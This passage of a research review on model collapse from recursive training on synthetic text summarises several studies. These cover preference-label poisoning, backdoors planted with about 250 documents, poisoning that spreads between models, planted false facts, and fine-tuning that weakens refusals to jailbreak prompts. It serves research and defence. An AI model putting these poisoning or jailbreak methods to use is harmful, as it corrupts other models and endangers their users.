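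Let r(x) measure how much honest users like output x, and s(x) how much malicious users favour it. Malicious users make a share φ of the choices. An honest user picks each displayed output with a probability proportional to e^r(x), and a malicious one with a probability proportional to e^s(x). If users see many outputs at a time and the next model reproduces their choices exactly, the distribution of outputs changes from p_t to

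p_(t+1)(x) = p_t(x) · [(1 − φ) · e^r(x)/E(e^r) + φ · e^s(x)/E(e^s)],

where E is the average over the current outputs. The average of e^r, which represents the value of the outputs to honest users, therefore changes by

(1 − φ) · Var(e^r)/E(e^r) + φ · Cov(e^r, e^s)/E(e^s).

The first term is the improvement from honest choices and is never negative. The second is negative if malicious users favour what honest users dislike. Wei and Zhang prove bounds with the same two components for any number of displayed outputs. Careless users do no lasting harm if their taste broadly agrees with everyone else's, but users who deliberately choose the opposite can stop or reverse the improvement.

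For example, suppose there are two kinds of output, A and B, and honest users shown one of each are three times as likely to choose A. Malicious users have the opposite preference. If malicious users make fewer than 25% of the choices, A still eventually makes up all the output. If they make 30%, A settles at 90% of the output, and if they make half, A settles at 50%. Honest selection alone therefore eliminates B, which counts as collapse under the definition based on lost modes. The attack makes the output worse for honest users but preserves some of its variety.

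The experiments used diffusion models that generate small images, with ten classes in one dataset and 100 in another. Wei and Zhang assumed that users ranked the classes in a fixed order of preference, with aircraft first in the ten-class dataset. In each generation, the model produced 50,000 images and trained on 25,000 selected from them. The attack reversed 20% of the labels that recorded which of two images a user preferred.

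With honest labels, the model generated more and more aircraft. When the attacker reversed labels at random, the model still produced a reasonable number of images from the favoured classes, although results varied widely between runs. When the attacker chose the labels for their effect, most images came from the three least popular classes. In the two-output example, 20% of malicious choices would have had no lasting effect. Labels probably had more influence in the experiment because a reward model learned to predict users' preferences from them and then scored other images.

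Testing only one generation would have underestimated this attack. On a scale from 1 for the least popular class to 10 for aircraft, the average image scored 6.36 after one round of honest selection and between 5.47 and 5.65 under various attacks. An even mixture of the classes would score 5.5, so the attacks at first only cancelled the improvement from honest selection. The score kept falling over further generations.

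The images did not get noticeably worse, so a check for blurred or distorted pictures would have missed the attack. Adding real images moved the mixture of classes back towards the original data but not towards what users preferred, and Wei and Zhang conclude that real data is not a sufficient defence. In research on collapse, however, a return to the original distribution would be a success. The experiment included no language models, used artificial preferences, and assumed that the attacker knew how many labels an attack would change.

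### Planted samples

An attacker only has to publish text where developers will collect it to plant a poisoned sample. Many studies have tested backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only when a prompt contains a trigger, such as an unusual phrase. Researchers used to express the amount of poison needed as a percentage of the training data, so attacks on large models seemed to require enormous numbers of documents.

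Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this assumption by training 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Half of the models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. The rest were all from the two smallest sizes and trained on half or double that amount. The planted documents were meant to teach the models to write gibberish after a trigger. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, which made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

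The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning. When Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer harmful requests that contained a trigger, the attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even as the number of clean ones rose from 1,000 to 100,000. This is probably because clean text almost never contains the trigger, so adding more of it gives the model almost no examples of the correct response to the trigger.

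Larger models are easier targets in one respect, because they train on more web pages while the attacker needs no more documents. With ordinary synthetic data, the evidence on the effect of model size is mixed. Further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German, but the study did not test whether backdoors survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant. An attacker may also need more examples to teach a model more complicated behaviour.

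*Gaperon* (2025), which describes a family of English and French models, provides evidence from much longer training. Its developers planted 25,600 examples for each of two triggers that switch the model's language. The triggers usually worked after training on trillions of tokens, even though the models had seen each example only once. But each trigger had about a hundred times as many examples as the 250-document attack used, so the result does not show that 250 would be enough at that scale.

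Poisoning matters for recursive training mainly if a poisoned model passes the poison on to models trained on its output. In *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs*, Liang, Ye and colleagues (2025) found poisoned content in fewer than 0.1% of poisoned source models' answers to ordinary questions. A model trained to praise a certain politician, for example, does so mainly when a question mentions him, and few questions do. In three large question collections, at most 0.24% of the questions concerned any of the topics they examined. Planting more poison in the source model's training data would not help the attacker much, because someone else chooses the questions.

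Liang and colleagues conclude that training on synthetic data strongly resists ordinary poisoning. But if the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share, a rate below 0.1% is not necessarily safe. In a collection of 939,343 questions, the rarer of two poisoned topics came up in 0.09%, or about 850 questions. That is more than the 250 examples reported for a simple backdoor, although the comparison is rough because biased opinions about a topic may need more examples. The argument for resistance is stronger for backdoors with unusual triggers, because ordinary users would hardly ever type the trigger, so the source model would have few chances to reproduce the behaviour.

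An attacker can also design poisoned data to spread from one model to another. Liang and colleagues describe a modified attack that makes a source model include the poisoned content in answers to unrelated questions. Models trained on these answers showed the planted behaviour about as often as the source model did. This attack may be easier to detect because the content appears in ordinary use.

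The experiment covered only one step, from source model to target model. If each poisoned example leads to fewer than one in the next generation's data, the poison dies out under replacement, and if it leads to more than one, it spreads. One successful step does not show which would happen over ten generations.

A model trained on planted errors can keep giving the same false answers even after its writing has broken down. *Layer of Truth* (2025) continued training pretrained models on text containing such errors. A seven-billion-parameter model trained only on poisoned text claimed that helium has the atomic number 4 and fluently explained that its nucleus contains four protons. With more training, models' explanations became repetitive and incoherent, but the false answers remained. In experiments by Keisha and colleagues, Gemma's factual accuracy also declined before its fluency, but the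 wrong answers came from the model's own errors rather than planted ones.

### Does fine-tuning on synthetic text weaken safeguards?

Synthetic data that nobody has tampered with can still make a model more vulnerable. Developers train assistants to refuse harmful requests, but earlier studies found that further fine-tuning on harmless text can weaken these refusals. *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (Schaffelder and Gatt, 2025; accepted for Findings of ACL 2026) tested whether this effect depends on who wrote the text.

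They fine-tuned the 8B and 70B versions of Llama 3.1 on about 15,000 questions, with answers from people, one source model or four source models. The single source was always a Llama model. Each group of four combined a Llama model with models of similar size from other companies. The groups were small (7 to 10 billion parameters), medium (70 to 123 billion) or large (such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3). For the 8B model, all the source models were small. They fine-tuned each target model in a single round, so the experiment did not test recursive training.

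Schaffelder and Gatt tested the safeguards with 886 plain harmful requests and 1,120 prompts that combined such requests with jailbreaks, which are instructions meant to trick a model into complying. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct rated the harmfulness and writing quality of each answer from 1 to 5. Answers that scored at least 4 for harmfulness count as harmful in the table. The last column gives the average writing quality of all answers to the jailbreak prompts, including refusals.

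| Target model and fine-tuning data | Perplexity on human text | Harmful answers, plain requests | Harmful answers, jailbreaks | Quality, jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **8B**, no fine-tuning | 8.33 | 1.3% | 38.0% | 4.46 |
| Llama 8B | 11.04 | 3.9% | 66.3% | 4.39 |
| Four small models | 6.88 | 2.1% | 59.4% | 4.10 |
| People | 4.34 | 47.2% | 54.5% | 2.70 |
| **70B**, no fine-tuning | 5.94 | 5.5% | 14.1% | 3.56 |
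| Llama 8B | 6.88 | 7.7% | 64.1% | 4.30 |
| Four small models | 5.11 | 1.9% | 39.6% | 3.81 |
| Llama 70B | 5.86 | 5.9% | 21.9% | 3.69 |
| Four medium models | 4.42 | 4.5% | 28.8% | 3.69 |
| Llama 405B | 5.71 | 3.5% | 30.1% | 3.69 |
| Four large models | 4.86 | 6.0% | 50.8% | 4.16 |
| People | 3.68 | 23.7% | 48.4% | 3.08 |

Using several source models consistently lowered perplexity compared with using one. The 8B model's perplexity on human text rose by 33% when it trained on its own answers but fell by 17% when it trained on answers from four models. Human answers lowered it most, partly because the test answers came from the same collection. With several sources, the wording within each answer also tended to be more varied, but the range of meanings hardly changed. Because the single source was always a Llama model, it is unclear how much of the benefit came from having several sources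 and how much from including other model families.

The safety results do not follow this pattern. Every kind of fine-tuning made both models more vulnerable to jailbreaks. Answers from four source models did less damage than answers from one when the source models were small, but more when they were medium or large. Schaffelder and Gatt suggest that each large model may have consistent safeguards, and that these conflict when a target model learns from several large models, but they did not test this explanation.

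Training on human answers weakened safeguards even against plain requests, while training on synthetic answers changed responses to these requests only slightly. However, many harmful answers from the models trained on human text were badly written. For example, the 8B model listed 52 nearly identical and mostly useless suggestions for stealing from an office. Because a competent answer to a harmful request is usually more dangerous than a badly written one, the study singles out a "danger zone" of answers that score at least 4 for both harmfulness and quality.

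The percentages for this zone are easy to misread because they have different denominators. About 39.4% of all answers that the four versions of the 8B model gave to jailbreak prompts were in the danger zone. The version trained on Llama 8B's answers produced 36.3% of those dangerous answers. Each version answered the same number of prompts, so about 57% of its own answers were dangerous (4 × 0.363 × 0.394). The same calculation gives 46% for the version trained on four small sources, 35% for the one without fine-tuning and 20% for the one trained on human text.

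For the 70B model, the version trained on Llama 8B's answers gave 44.2% of the dangerous answers in its comparison group, but the paper doesn't give the size of that group's danger zone. The groups can still be compared because each includes the same model trained on human text. The versions trained on four small, medium and large sources gave about 1.2, 1.0 and 1.8 times as many dangerous answers as that model. The paper describes a steady rise with the size of the sources, which is true of the shares (24.2%, 29.4% and 39.6%), but the first increase occurs only because the total number of dangerous answers differs between groups.

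The appendix contains a similar slip. It says that five of the six models trained on human text or on answers from small models gave harmful responses to more than half of the prompts, but the table of harmful answers shows that only four did, all in the jailbreak test.

#### A model as judge

A related experiment gives reason to doubt some of the quality ratings. Schaffelder and Gatt had the fine-tuned models choose the better of two summaries of a news article. The judge's choice gave each summary a score, with 0.5 meaning no preference. They measured self-preference as the judge's average score for summaries by its original Llama model minus its average score for summaries by other models.

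| Training of the judge | 8B judge | 70B judge |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 0.258 | 0.238 |
| One source model | 0.193 | 0.122 to 0.179 |
| Four source models | 0.159 | 0.115 to 0.126 |
| People | −0.013 | 0.060 |

Fine-tuning reduced self-preference, and fine-tuning on human text reduced it most. But the 8B judge trained on human text gave every source a score between 0.49 and 0.51, as random choice would. It may have lost its ability to tell good summaries from bad ones rather than become fair. When the judges rated one summary at a time, self-preference was much weaker or absent even without fine-tuning.

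The judge in the safety test was an unmodified Llama 70B, which strongly preferred Llama's summaries to ones written by people. It may therefore have overrated answers from models trained on Llama's text and underrated answers in a more human style. In one published example, it gave an answer the highest harmfulness score, then praised the same answer as a well-crafted refusal when rating its quality. Schaffelder and Gatt acknowledge that human raters should check a sample of the results.

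The findings also come from only one family of target models, tested on English text and single-question conversations. All fine-tuning used LoRA, which limits how much a model can change, so full fine-tuning might have had a larger effect. The large increases in harmful answers are good evidence that these safeguards are fragile, but the differences between source models may not hold for other families of target models.

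### Resisting collapse and resisting attack

Resistance to collapse and resistance to attack are different properties, and a test of one doesn't predict the result of a test of the other. After training on answers from four large models, Llama 70B predicted human text better than before, with 18% lower perplexity, but it gave harmful answers to jailbreak prompts 3.6 times as often. Both measures got worse when it trained on Llama 8B's answers.

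Some protections against collapse could also preserve poisoned data. If 250 planted documents are in the original data, accumulation keeps all of them in every later training set. Replacement removes them after the first generation, so only what the model reproduces from them can survive. With fixed-budget accumulation, the fifth generation would train on about 50 of them, fewer than the 100 that failed in Souly and colleagues' experiments. A filter that protects rare text may also protect rare triggers, which ordinary recursive training might gradually remove along with other rare text.

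Fresh outside data creates a similar problem. In the theory by Jangjoo and colleagues, one outside observation per generation is enough to prevent collapse. If an attacker supplies that observation, the model is drawn towards the attacker's distribution instead of the true one. The human data that prevents collapse therefore needs close checking, even though it is a small share of the training set.

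## Does resilience found in one model carry over to others?

Resilience could carry over in three separate ways. Other models might also survive several generations of synthetic text, the same training method might protect them, or the resilient model might also learn safely from text that other models wrote. Replacing real text with synthetic text has harmed every family of language models in the comparisons below, but the amount of harm and the most effective remedy differ between models. Few experiments let models from different families train on each other's output, so there is less evidence on whether models withstand each other's text better than their own.

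### Repeating a result in another model

Model families overlap in training data and design. Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2026), in *What Happens When Generative AI Models Train Recursively on Each Other's Outputs?*, compared published descriptions of training data and found that GPT, Jamba, Llama, PaLM and Phi all used parts of Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages. Similar responses in two families may therefore partly reflect shared text and the transformer design that nearly all families use.

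The table covers studies that tested a finding or a remedy in more than one model. The last three rows concern remedies.

| Study | Models | Data rule and generations | Measure | Did it hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gerstgrasser and colleagues | GPT-2 (9M), Llama-2 (12M to 126M) | Replacement and accumulation, 4 | Test loss | Yes. Loss rose only under replacement |
| Guo, Wu and Yiu | LLaMA-2-7B, Mistral-7B | Replacement, 10 | Rare constructions and regular word forms | Yes. Results were similar |
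| *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* | OPT and GPT-2, two sizes each | Replacement, 10 | Perplexity on human text | Yes. Single models got worse in both families |
| Vu and colleagues | OPT-350M, Llama 3.2 (1B and 3B) | Newest synthetic text, with or without original human data, 15 (8 for 3B) | Loss on a model's own task | Yes. Loss rose clearly only without human data |
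| Song and colleagues | Four code models | Replacement, 5 | Problems solved on HumanEval+ | Partly. All declined, but the best verifier differed |
| Liu and Han | Eight base models | Replacement, 3 | Coherence of the output | No. Three became incoherent and five drifted slowly |
| Drayson and colleagues, sampling method | GPT-2, SmolLM2 | Replacement, 9 | Perplexity on human text | No. The ranking changed |
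| Drayson and colleagues, resampling | GPT-2, SmolLM2 | Pool with half human text, 9 | Perplexity on human text | Partly. It fell by up to 26% in GPT-2 and 2.5% in SmolLM2 |
| Truncated cross-entropy | Llama 3.2 1B, Gemma 3 1B | Part of the data regenerated each time, 5 | Generations until factual accuracy fell below 75% | Partly. It helped in three of four tests |

The most consistent result is that models degrade less when human data is kept than when it is discarded. This also happens in simple statistical models, so it probably doesn't depend on details of a particular language model. The speed of decline depends much more on the model. In Liu and Han's experiment, three models became incoherent, which a developer would not have predicted from testing only StableLM.

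Even within one study, some effects repeat in another model family and others do not. In *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, larger models in both the OPT and GPT-2 families did best when the researchers divided the training text among more models. More training text, however, increased the best number of models for OPT-350M in runs of fewer than eight rounds but reduced it for GPT-2.

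### Using a remedy on another model

A remedy may help two models but need different settings for each. To test whether it transfers, researchers have to choose its settings on one model and keep them unchanged on the next. If they retune it for every model, they show only that good settings exist for each.

Of the four random sampling methods that Drayson and colleagues tested, temperature 0.9 was best for GPT-2 and worst for SmolLM2, while unrestricted sampling at temperature 1 was the reverse. Compared with using each model's own best method, using SmolLM2's best method for GPT-2 would raise perplexity by 31%, and using GPT-2's best method for SmolLM2 would raise it by 60%. Both models did better with either method than with beam search, so the broad advice to sample randomly does transfer.

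The same truncated cross-entropy threshold can affect two models differently, because it excludes more of the training text from the loss for a model that starts out more confident. This may partly explain the uneven results, although the data also matter, since Llama benefited on only one of its two datasets.

The surprise filter partly adapts to each model because it ranks documents by the model's own perplexity, so it can select different documents for two models from the same pool. Gambetta and colleagues report that it mitigated collapse consistently across four language models and three text collections. Ranking also means that developers do not need to transfer a fixed perplexity threshold between models. However, favouring surprising text still suits only models whose main problem is narrowing.

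### Does another model's text do less harm?

A weak model may do better on a stronger model's output simply because it contains fewer mistakes. The extra loss D(s, t), from the proposed comparison of architectures, can separate this from an effect of the pairing. With s as the source and t as the target, the quantity to measure for two models A and B is

I = D(A, B) + D(B, A) − D(A, A) − D(B, B).

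Each model appears once as a source and once as a target on both sides of the subtraction, so general differences between the models in text quality and sensitivity cancel. If I is negative, the two models together degrade less when trained on each other's text than when trained on their own.

For example, suppose model A loses 0.30 on its own text and 0.40 on B's, while model B loses 0.50 on its own text and 0.35 on A's. Both models lose less on A's text, and the value of I is only −0.05. Someone who tested only B would wrongly conclude that foreign text is much safer.

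*The Perils of Generative Model Inbreeding* (Stein, 2024), a master's thesis, was an early attempt to test training across model families. Stein trained OPT-350M on a dataset, used it to generate a new one, and trained Llama-2 on that, then compared the result with Llama-2 trained on its own output. Stein expected a model to lose less diversity when trained on another model's text than on its own, because it might treat that text as if a person had written it.

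This design measures D(OPT, Llama) and D(Llama, Llama), but calculating I also requires the results for OPT as a target. Any difference could therefore come from the quality of OPT's text. The share of human text in the starting data also fell by 25 percentage points in each cycle, from 100% to 0%, so the effect of more cycles is hard to separate from the effect of less human data. Even without these problems, a thesis on one pair of models would be weak evidence about model families in general.

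*Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* comes closer to the required comparison. OPT-125M did better when paired with GPT-2 than with a second copy of itself, and GPT-2 also had lower perplexity when paired with OPT-125M. If GPT-2 had simply written better text, OPT would have done better with GPT-2's text, but GPT-2 should have done worse with OPT's. Both models did better, which suggests that the combination itself helped.

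One possible explanation is that OPT and GPT-2 had each learned something in pretraining that the other had not. Another is that the mixed pair produced fewer duplicates. The models in a pair trained on the same human text and continued the same passages using beam search, which makes no random choices. Two copies of OPT may therefore have written nearly the same dataset twice, whereas OPT and GPT-2 wrote two different continuations of each passage. A control with two different samples from the same model would help separate these explanations.

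### Groups of models that share their output

The main experiment in the same study varied the number of models rather than their families. Groups of 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of one pretrained model split a fixed amount of text and pooled their output in every round, as in the size comparison. The researchers judged each group by its average perplexity across all its models and rounds.

A single model was best only in short runs, of up to three rounds for OPT-125M and two for GPT-2. Over ten rounds, groups of four did best in both families. Groups of sixteen started with relatively high perplexity because each model had little text to learn from, but they improved over time. When the OPT-125M runs were extended to 20 rounds, the best group size kept rising. Replacing 10% of the synthetic text with human text in each round helped single models most but hardly changed the best group size.

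Dividing the text also gives each model less synthetic data to train on, which alone could slow the damage. The researchers separately tested smaller training sets and additional similar models, and neither fully explained the advantage of the diverse groups. The result still applies only to groups that divide a fixed supply of text. It does not show that a model from such a group would resist collapse for longer if it later trained alone.

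Vu and colleagues studied models that began with different knowledge. In their main experiment, they gave two copies of the same pretrained model a shared collection of books, then added a private dataset of science questions for one and grade-school maths problems for the other. In every later generation, the models trained on 12,500 examples drawn from their original human data, the newest synthetic text from both models, or an equal mix of the two. The paper describes this as fixed-budget accumulation, but the pool did not include earlier synthetic batches.

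The table shows how test loss changed for the two Llama 3.2 1B models over 15 generations.

| Model and test | Human data only | Half synthetic | Synthetic only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science model on science | 2.8 to 2.9 | 2.8 to 2.9 | 2.8 to 3.0 |
| Maths model on maths | 1.2 to 1.2 | 1.2 to 1.3 | 1.2 to 1.9 |
| Science model on maths | 2.0 to 2.5 | 2.0 to 1.4 | 2.0 to 1.8 |
| Maths model on science | 3.7 to 4.2 | 3.7 to 3.0 | 3.7 to 3.0 |

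When half the training text was synthetic, each model kept nearly all of its performance on its own subject and improved clearly on its partner's. The same pattern appeared with OPT-350M, the 3B version of Llama, and groups of three models. Vu and colleagues also derive this benefit for linear regression. A model whose human data omit some features gives biased estimates, but this bias can shrink towards zero over the generations if another model's data cover the missing features.

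The improvement shows that synthetic text can carry knowledge from one model to another. We can't conclude that another model's text does less damage than a model's own, because the models in each group came from the same base model and no control group trained only on its own output. When trained only on synthetic text, both models still got worse at their own subjects, even though half of that text came from a partner model.

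The exchange also made the models more alike. Vu and colleagues compared embeddings of the Llama models' answers to science prompts and found that average similarity rose from 0.73 to 0.88 when half the training text was synthetic, but fell to 0.70 with human data only. On the shared books, similarity rose in both cases, to 0.64 with synthetic text and 0.59 without it. Each model in a group can therefore gain knowledge while the group loses variety, and measuring each model's loss would detect only the gain.

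Models from different families can also become more alike. Wang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Web Dynamics*, put 20 posts about cryptocurrencies into a shared collection and repeatedly asked Llama-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-7B and Mistral-7B for one sentence on the future of Bitcoin. In each round, they gave every model a random half of the collection to read before answering, then added one answer from each model to the collection. After 60 rounds, the combined distance between the models' average answers had fallen from about 20 to about 5. By then, all three predicted that mainstream adoption would continue or grow, and they gave nearly the same reasons.

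By then 180 of the 200 posts were synthetic. But the models only read the posts in their prompts, and their weights never changed, so without the posts they would have answered as they did at the start. For at least one question, differences in pretraining did not stop the models' answers from converging when they all read the same growing pool of posts. The experiment did not test how well their weights would withstand recursive training.

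### When a model's position decides its fate

*When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* links whether a model collapses to its place in the network of data suppliers. An arrow runs from each source to every model that trains on its output. A source with no incoming arrow never changes and counts as stable. Such sources include human data and any model trained once on human data and never retrained.

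A model is an unstable source if it keeps training but no path of arrows leads to it from any stable source. By the theorem, these models and all those downstream of them collapse, and no others do. Collapse here means that the ratio

error of the model / error after training on the same amount of human data

has no upper limit as the number of training rounds goes to infinity.

Four hypothetical models, A, B, C and D, each estimate an average from n observations per round. All start with an estimate from human data. In later rounds, A trains on equal amounts of human data and its own output, B only on A's output, C only on its own output, and D on 90% human data and 10% output from C. Each new sample adds an error with variance σ²/n, the unit used in the table.

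| Model | Does it collapse? | Squared error after 10 rounds | After 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| B | No | 2.33 | 2.33 |
| C | Yes | 11 | 1,001 |
| D | Yes | 1.1 | 11 |

A's error settles because the human half of its data halves the old error in every round. Its long-run squared error V satisfies V = V/4 + 1, so V = 4/3. B inherits this squared error and adds 1 for its own sample. C keeps all its earlier errors and adds 1 to the squared error in every round, so its error grows without limit. D receives only a tenth of C's error, or a hundredth of its square, but this share also grows without limit.

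The example shows that human data can fail to protect a model. D collapses even though 90% of its data comes from people, while B avoids collapse without getting any human data directly. But D is more accurate than B for about the first 130 rounds, which would take more than 60 years for a laboratory that retrained its model twice a year. The theorem describes what happens eventually, so it can be a poor guide to which model is better after ten generations.

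Adding one arrow can change the result for the whole network. If A also trained on some of C's output in every round, A and B would both collapse. If C instead received a constant 1% of human data, none of the four models would collapse. But C's error would level off at about 50, so a model can avoid collapse under this definition and still be very inaccurate.

The proofs cover linear regression and, for very large samples, a broader class of statistical models fitted by minimising average error. They assume that every source feeding a model supplies at least a fixed share of that model's data, and that all models try to learn the same distribution. The regression result also requires sample sizes to grow more slowly than the number of rounds. The proofs do not cover language models, or differences between model families, since all the models in the network have the same form. Within the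 theory, one of two identical models can collapse while the other does not, depending on their positions in the network, so resilience in one position would not necessarily carry over to another.

### What passes between models with a shared base

Subliminal learning is limited evidence that resilience spreads from model to model. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) instructed a version of GPT-4.1 nano to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. They removed any output that contained something else, then fine-tuned an ordinary copy of GPT-4.1 nano on the lists. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal about 60% of the time, up from 12% before. The effect usually disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models.

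A simplified version of their mathematical argument shows why the shared base matters. Suppose that teacher and student start with the same parameters and that training has moved the teacher's by a small amount Δ. For an input x, let J(x) describe how the model's output responds to small changes in its parameters. The outputs of teacher and student then differ by about J(x)Δ. If the student takes a small step, of size η, to reduce the squared difference, its parameters change by ηJ(x)ᵀJ(x)Δ. The overlap between this step and the teacher's change is

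η · Δᵀ J(x)ᵀ J(x) Δ = η · ‖J(x)Δ‖²,

which is never negative. Learning to imitate the teacher on any input therefore moves the student in the teacher's direction or at least not away from it, even if the input has nothing to do with owls. The argument fails if the two models start with different parameters, because the same change can then have a different meaning in each.

In *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues (2025) later found that subliminal learning is fragile. They traced much of the effect to a small number of tokens where teachers with different preferences would have made different choices. Excluding those tokens from training removed most of the transfer. Small changes such as rephrasing the prompts were usually enough to suppress it.

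These experiments concern preferences and other traits that a model already shows. Resilience is a model's response to further training on poor data, and a student could copy a teacher's preferences without copying that response. To test whether resilience transfers, researchers would have to train one student on text from a resilient teacher and another on text from a fragile one, then give both the same recursive training. No published experiment appears to have done this. Subliminal learning may be another reason why models with the same base became more alike when they exchanged text in the experiments by Vu and colleagues, but those experiments did not test for hidden signals.

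### Minimum evidence for transferable resilience

Showing that resilience carries over would require testing several base models with separately trained weights, ideally with known differences in pretraining data. Two models are too few, because a remedy with no effect, if equally likely to appear helpful or harmful in each model, would appear to help both 25% of the time. It would appear to help all of five models about 3% of the time. Several sizes from one family are useful for studying size, but they do not count as separate families.

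The experiment would also need the same safeguards as the controlled comparison of architectures: training on each model's own output and on a common source, a control with human text, several random seeds, and separate measures of common text, rare text, variety and skill. Researchers would have to choose the remedy's settings and the threshold for collapse on one model, then use both unchanged on the others. The number of generations and the rule for what data each generation trains on must also be the same for every model, because a model that lasted ten generations with 10% human text has not shown more resistance than one that lasted five without any.

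None of the studies in the first table meets all these conditions. Studies should report the worst outcome as well as the average, because a remedy that helps four models and ruins a fifth could look successful on average. A developer about to use it on a sixth model would need to know about the failure.

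## How exposed are models trained on today's web?

Researchers control how much of the training text is synthetic in most experiments on collapse, but developers who train on web pages can only estimate it. Recent counts suggest that by mid-2026 language models had written or edited between a tenth and a quarter of the pages online, and a larger share of new ones. The danger to future models depends on which pages developers select and how much older human text they keep.

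### How many pages do machines write?

Most counts of AI-written pages use Common Crawl, an archive that adds a new snapshot of the public web about once a month. For the Pew Research Center study *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) drew 10,000 English pages at random from each of 49 snapshots. A detector flagged 10% of the pages from July 2026 as written or substantially edited by AI. Among pages with a publication date after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, it flagged 35%. But only 10% to 15% of pages carry a date, and Pew notes in its methodology that these are not a random subset.

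Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, reported a much higher figure, estimating that 24% of pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. They analysed 5.1 million pages in all languages from 71 snapshots and corrected for detector errors. The estimated share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

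Other studies counted only new material. Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, sampled English-language websites by the month the Internet Archive first saved them. Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025) describes the company Graphite's analysis of 65,000 web addresses. Law (2025), in *74% of New Webpages Include AI Content*, reports results from Ahrefs, a search-marketing company that ran its own detector on 900,000 new English pages, one per domain.

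| Study | What it counted | Share with AI text |
|---|---|---|
| Bestvater and colleagues | All English pages, July 2026 | 10% |
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages in all languages with at least 500 characters of main text, August 2026 | 24% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | New websites, first half of 2025 | About 35% |
| Graphite, in Axios | Articles published since November 2024 | About half |
| Law | New pages, April 2025 | 74% (2.5% wholly AI, 71.7% mixed) |

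Much of the difference between the estimates arises because the studies counted different things. Old pages stay online, so AI's share of the whole web rises more slowly than its share of new pages. Law's 74% includes any page on which the detector found some AI text, even if a person wrote most of it. Sampling one page per domain also gives small sites more weight, and Visokay and colleagues found AI text most often on sites that few others link to. The share of AI text was 27.5% on the least connected domains and 11.6% on the most connected ones, such as the Internet Archive and Harvard. In Pew's samples from 2026, about 9% of .com pages showed signs of AI writing, compared with about 1% of .edu and .gov pages.

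### What detectors miss

Detectors look for statistical traces of machine writing. GPTZero measures how predictable the words are and how much this varies across a text. Pangram, whose detectors several of these studies used, trains a neural network to tell human and machine text apart. The version in the Pew study scores each page from 0 (human) to 1 (AI), and the researchers counted pages scoring at least 0.2 as AI. That version is based on *EditLens* (Thai, Emi and colleagues, 2025), which showed that AI-edited text can be distinguished from both human and fully AI-generated text. A page that someone wrote and then polished with a chatbot may therefore count as AI.

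Epoch AI, a research organisation, tested three commercial detectors on passages of about 500 words. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of 495 human passages, and Originality.ai flagged 4%. With a basic prompt, at most 1% of AI passages escaped detection. When the models had to imitate a particular author, 10% to 18% escaped, and for scientific writing, 24% to 29% did. Open-source detectors did much worse, misclassifying up to 78% of human text, according to BFI's *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), a University of Chicago research brief. Law gives no error rate for the Ahrefs detector.

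If a detector catches a share s of AI pages and wrongly flags a share f of human ones, and the true share of AI pages is π, it flags

q = s · π + f · (1 − π).

Pew's detector flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, when hardly any could have been AI-written, so its false-positive rate, f, is about 1%. Visokay and colleagues also used early snapshots to estimate f, and they estimated s, the share of AI pages a detector catches, from labelled texts. If missed pages alone explained the gap between Pew's 10% and Visokay and colleagues' 24%, Pew's detector would have to catch only about 39% of AI pages. That seems low given Epoch AI's results, although Epoch AI tested a commercial version and web text is messier.

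Page selection probably explains part of the gap. Visokay and colleagues excluded pages with little main text, such as login pages, while Pew mentions no minimum length in its methodology. Language makes the gap harder to explain, because Visokay and colleagues found more AI text on English pages than on others. The true share is uncertain, but both studies show a steep rise.

The detector's verdicts on individual pages are less reliable than its totals. Pew also ran 62,370 pages through a commercial version of Pangram, and the two versions agreed on 96% of them. Most pages were human-written, though, so the versions would often have agreed by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, was 0.61. Together, the two figures imply that when one version flagged a page, the other also flagged it only about 63% of the time. A developer who filtered training data with such a detector would remove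 somewhat different pages depending on the version.

### From pages to training tokens

A model learns from tokens, so the share of pages that contain AI text can overstate exposure. Law's data offer a rough illustration. The Ahrefs team sorted mixed pages by how much of the text their detector attributed to AI: 11–40%, 41–70% or 71–99%, with the remainder presumably at 10% or less. Taking the middle of each range and assuming equally long pages, AI wrote about 26% to 34% of the text, although 74% of the pages contained some. (The range reflects an ambiguity in Law's article, which may give the size of each group as a share of all pages or of mixed pages only.)

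Developers also combine snapshots from many years. At the growth rates Visokay and colleagues report, AI text would appear on about 7% of pages in a corpus with equal numbers of pages from one August snapshot per year from 2019 to 2026, compared with 24% in a corpus from the latest snapshot alone. Real corpora differ from both because developers remove duplicates, filter for quality and add books, code and other sources. Filtering could lower the share of AI text if it favours well-connected sites, or raise it if it favours fluent, tidy prose.

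### Why the worst outcomes may be avoidable

Schaeffer and colleagues asked which predictions of collapse apply to how laboratories pretrain models on web text. They describe five trends: computing power is growing, datasets are growing, data quality is improving, synthetic text is added to older text instead of replacing it, and the share of text written by humans is falling. The training datasets for Meta's first three generations of Llama models, for example, grew from 1.4 trillion tokens to 2 trillion and then 15 trillion.

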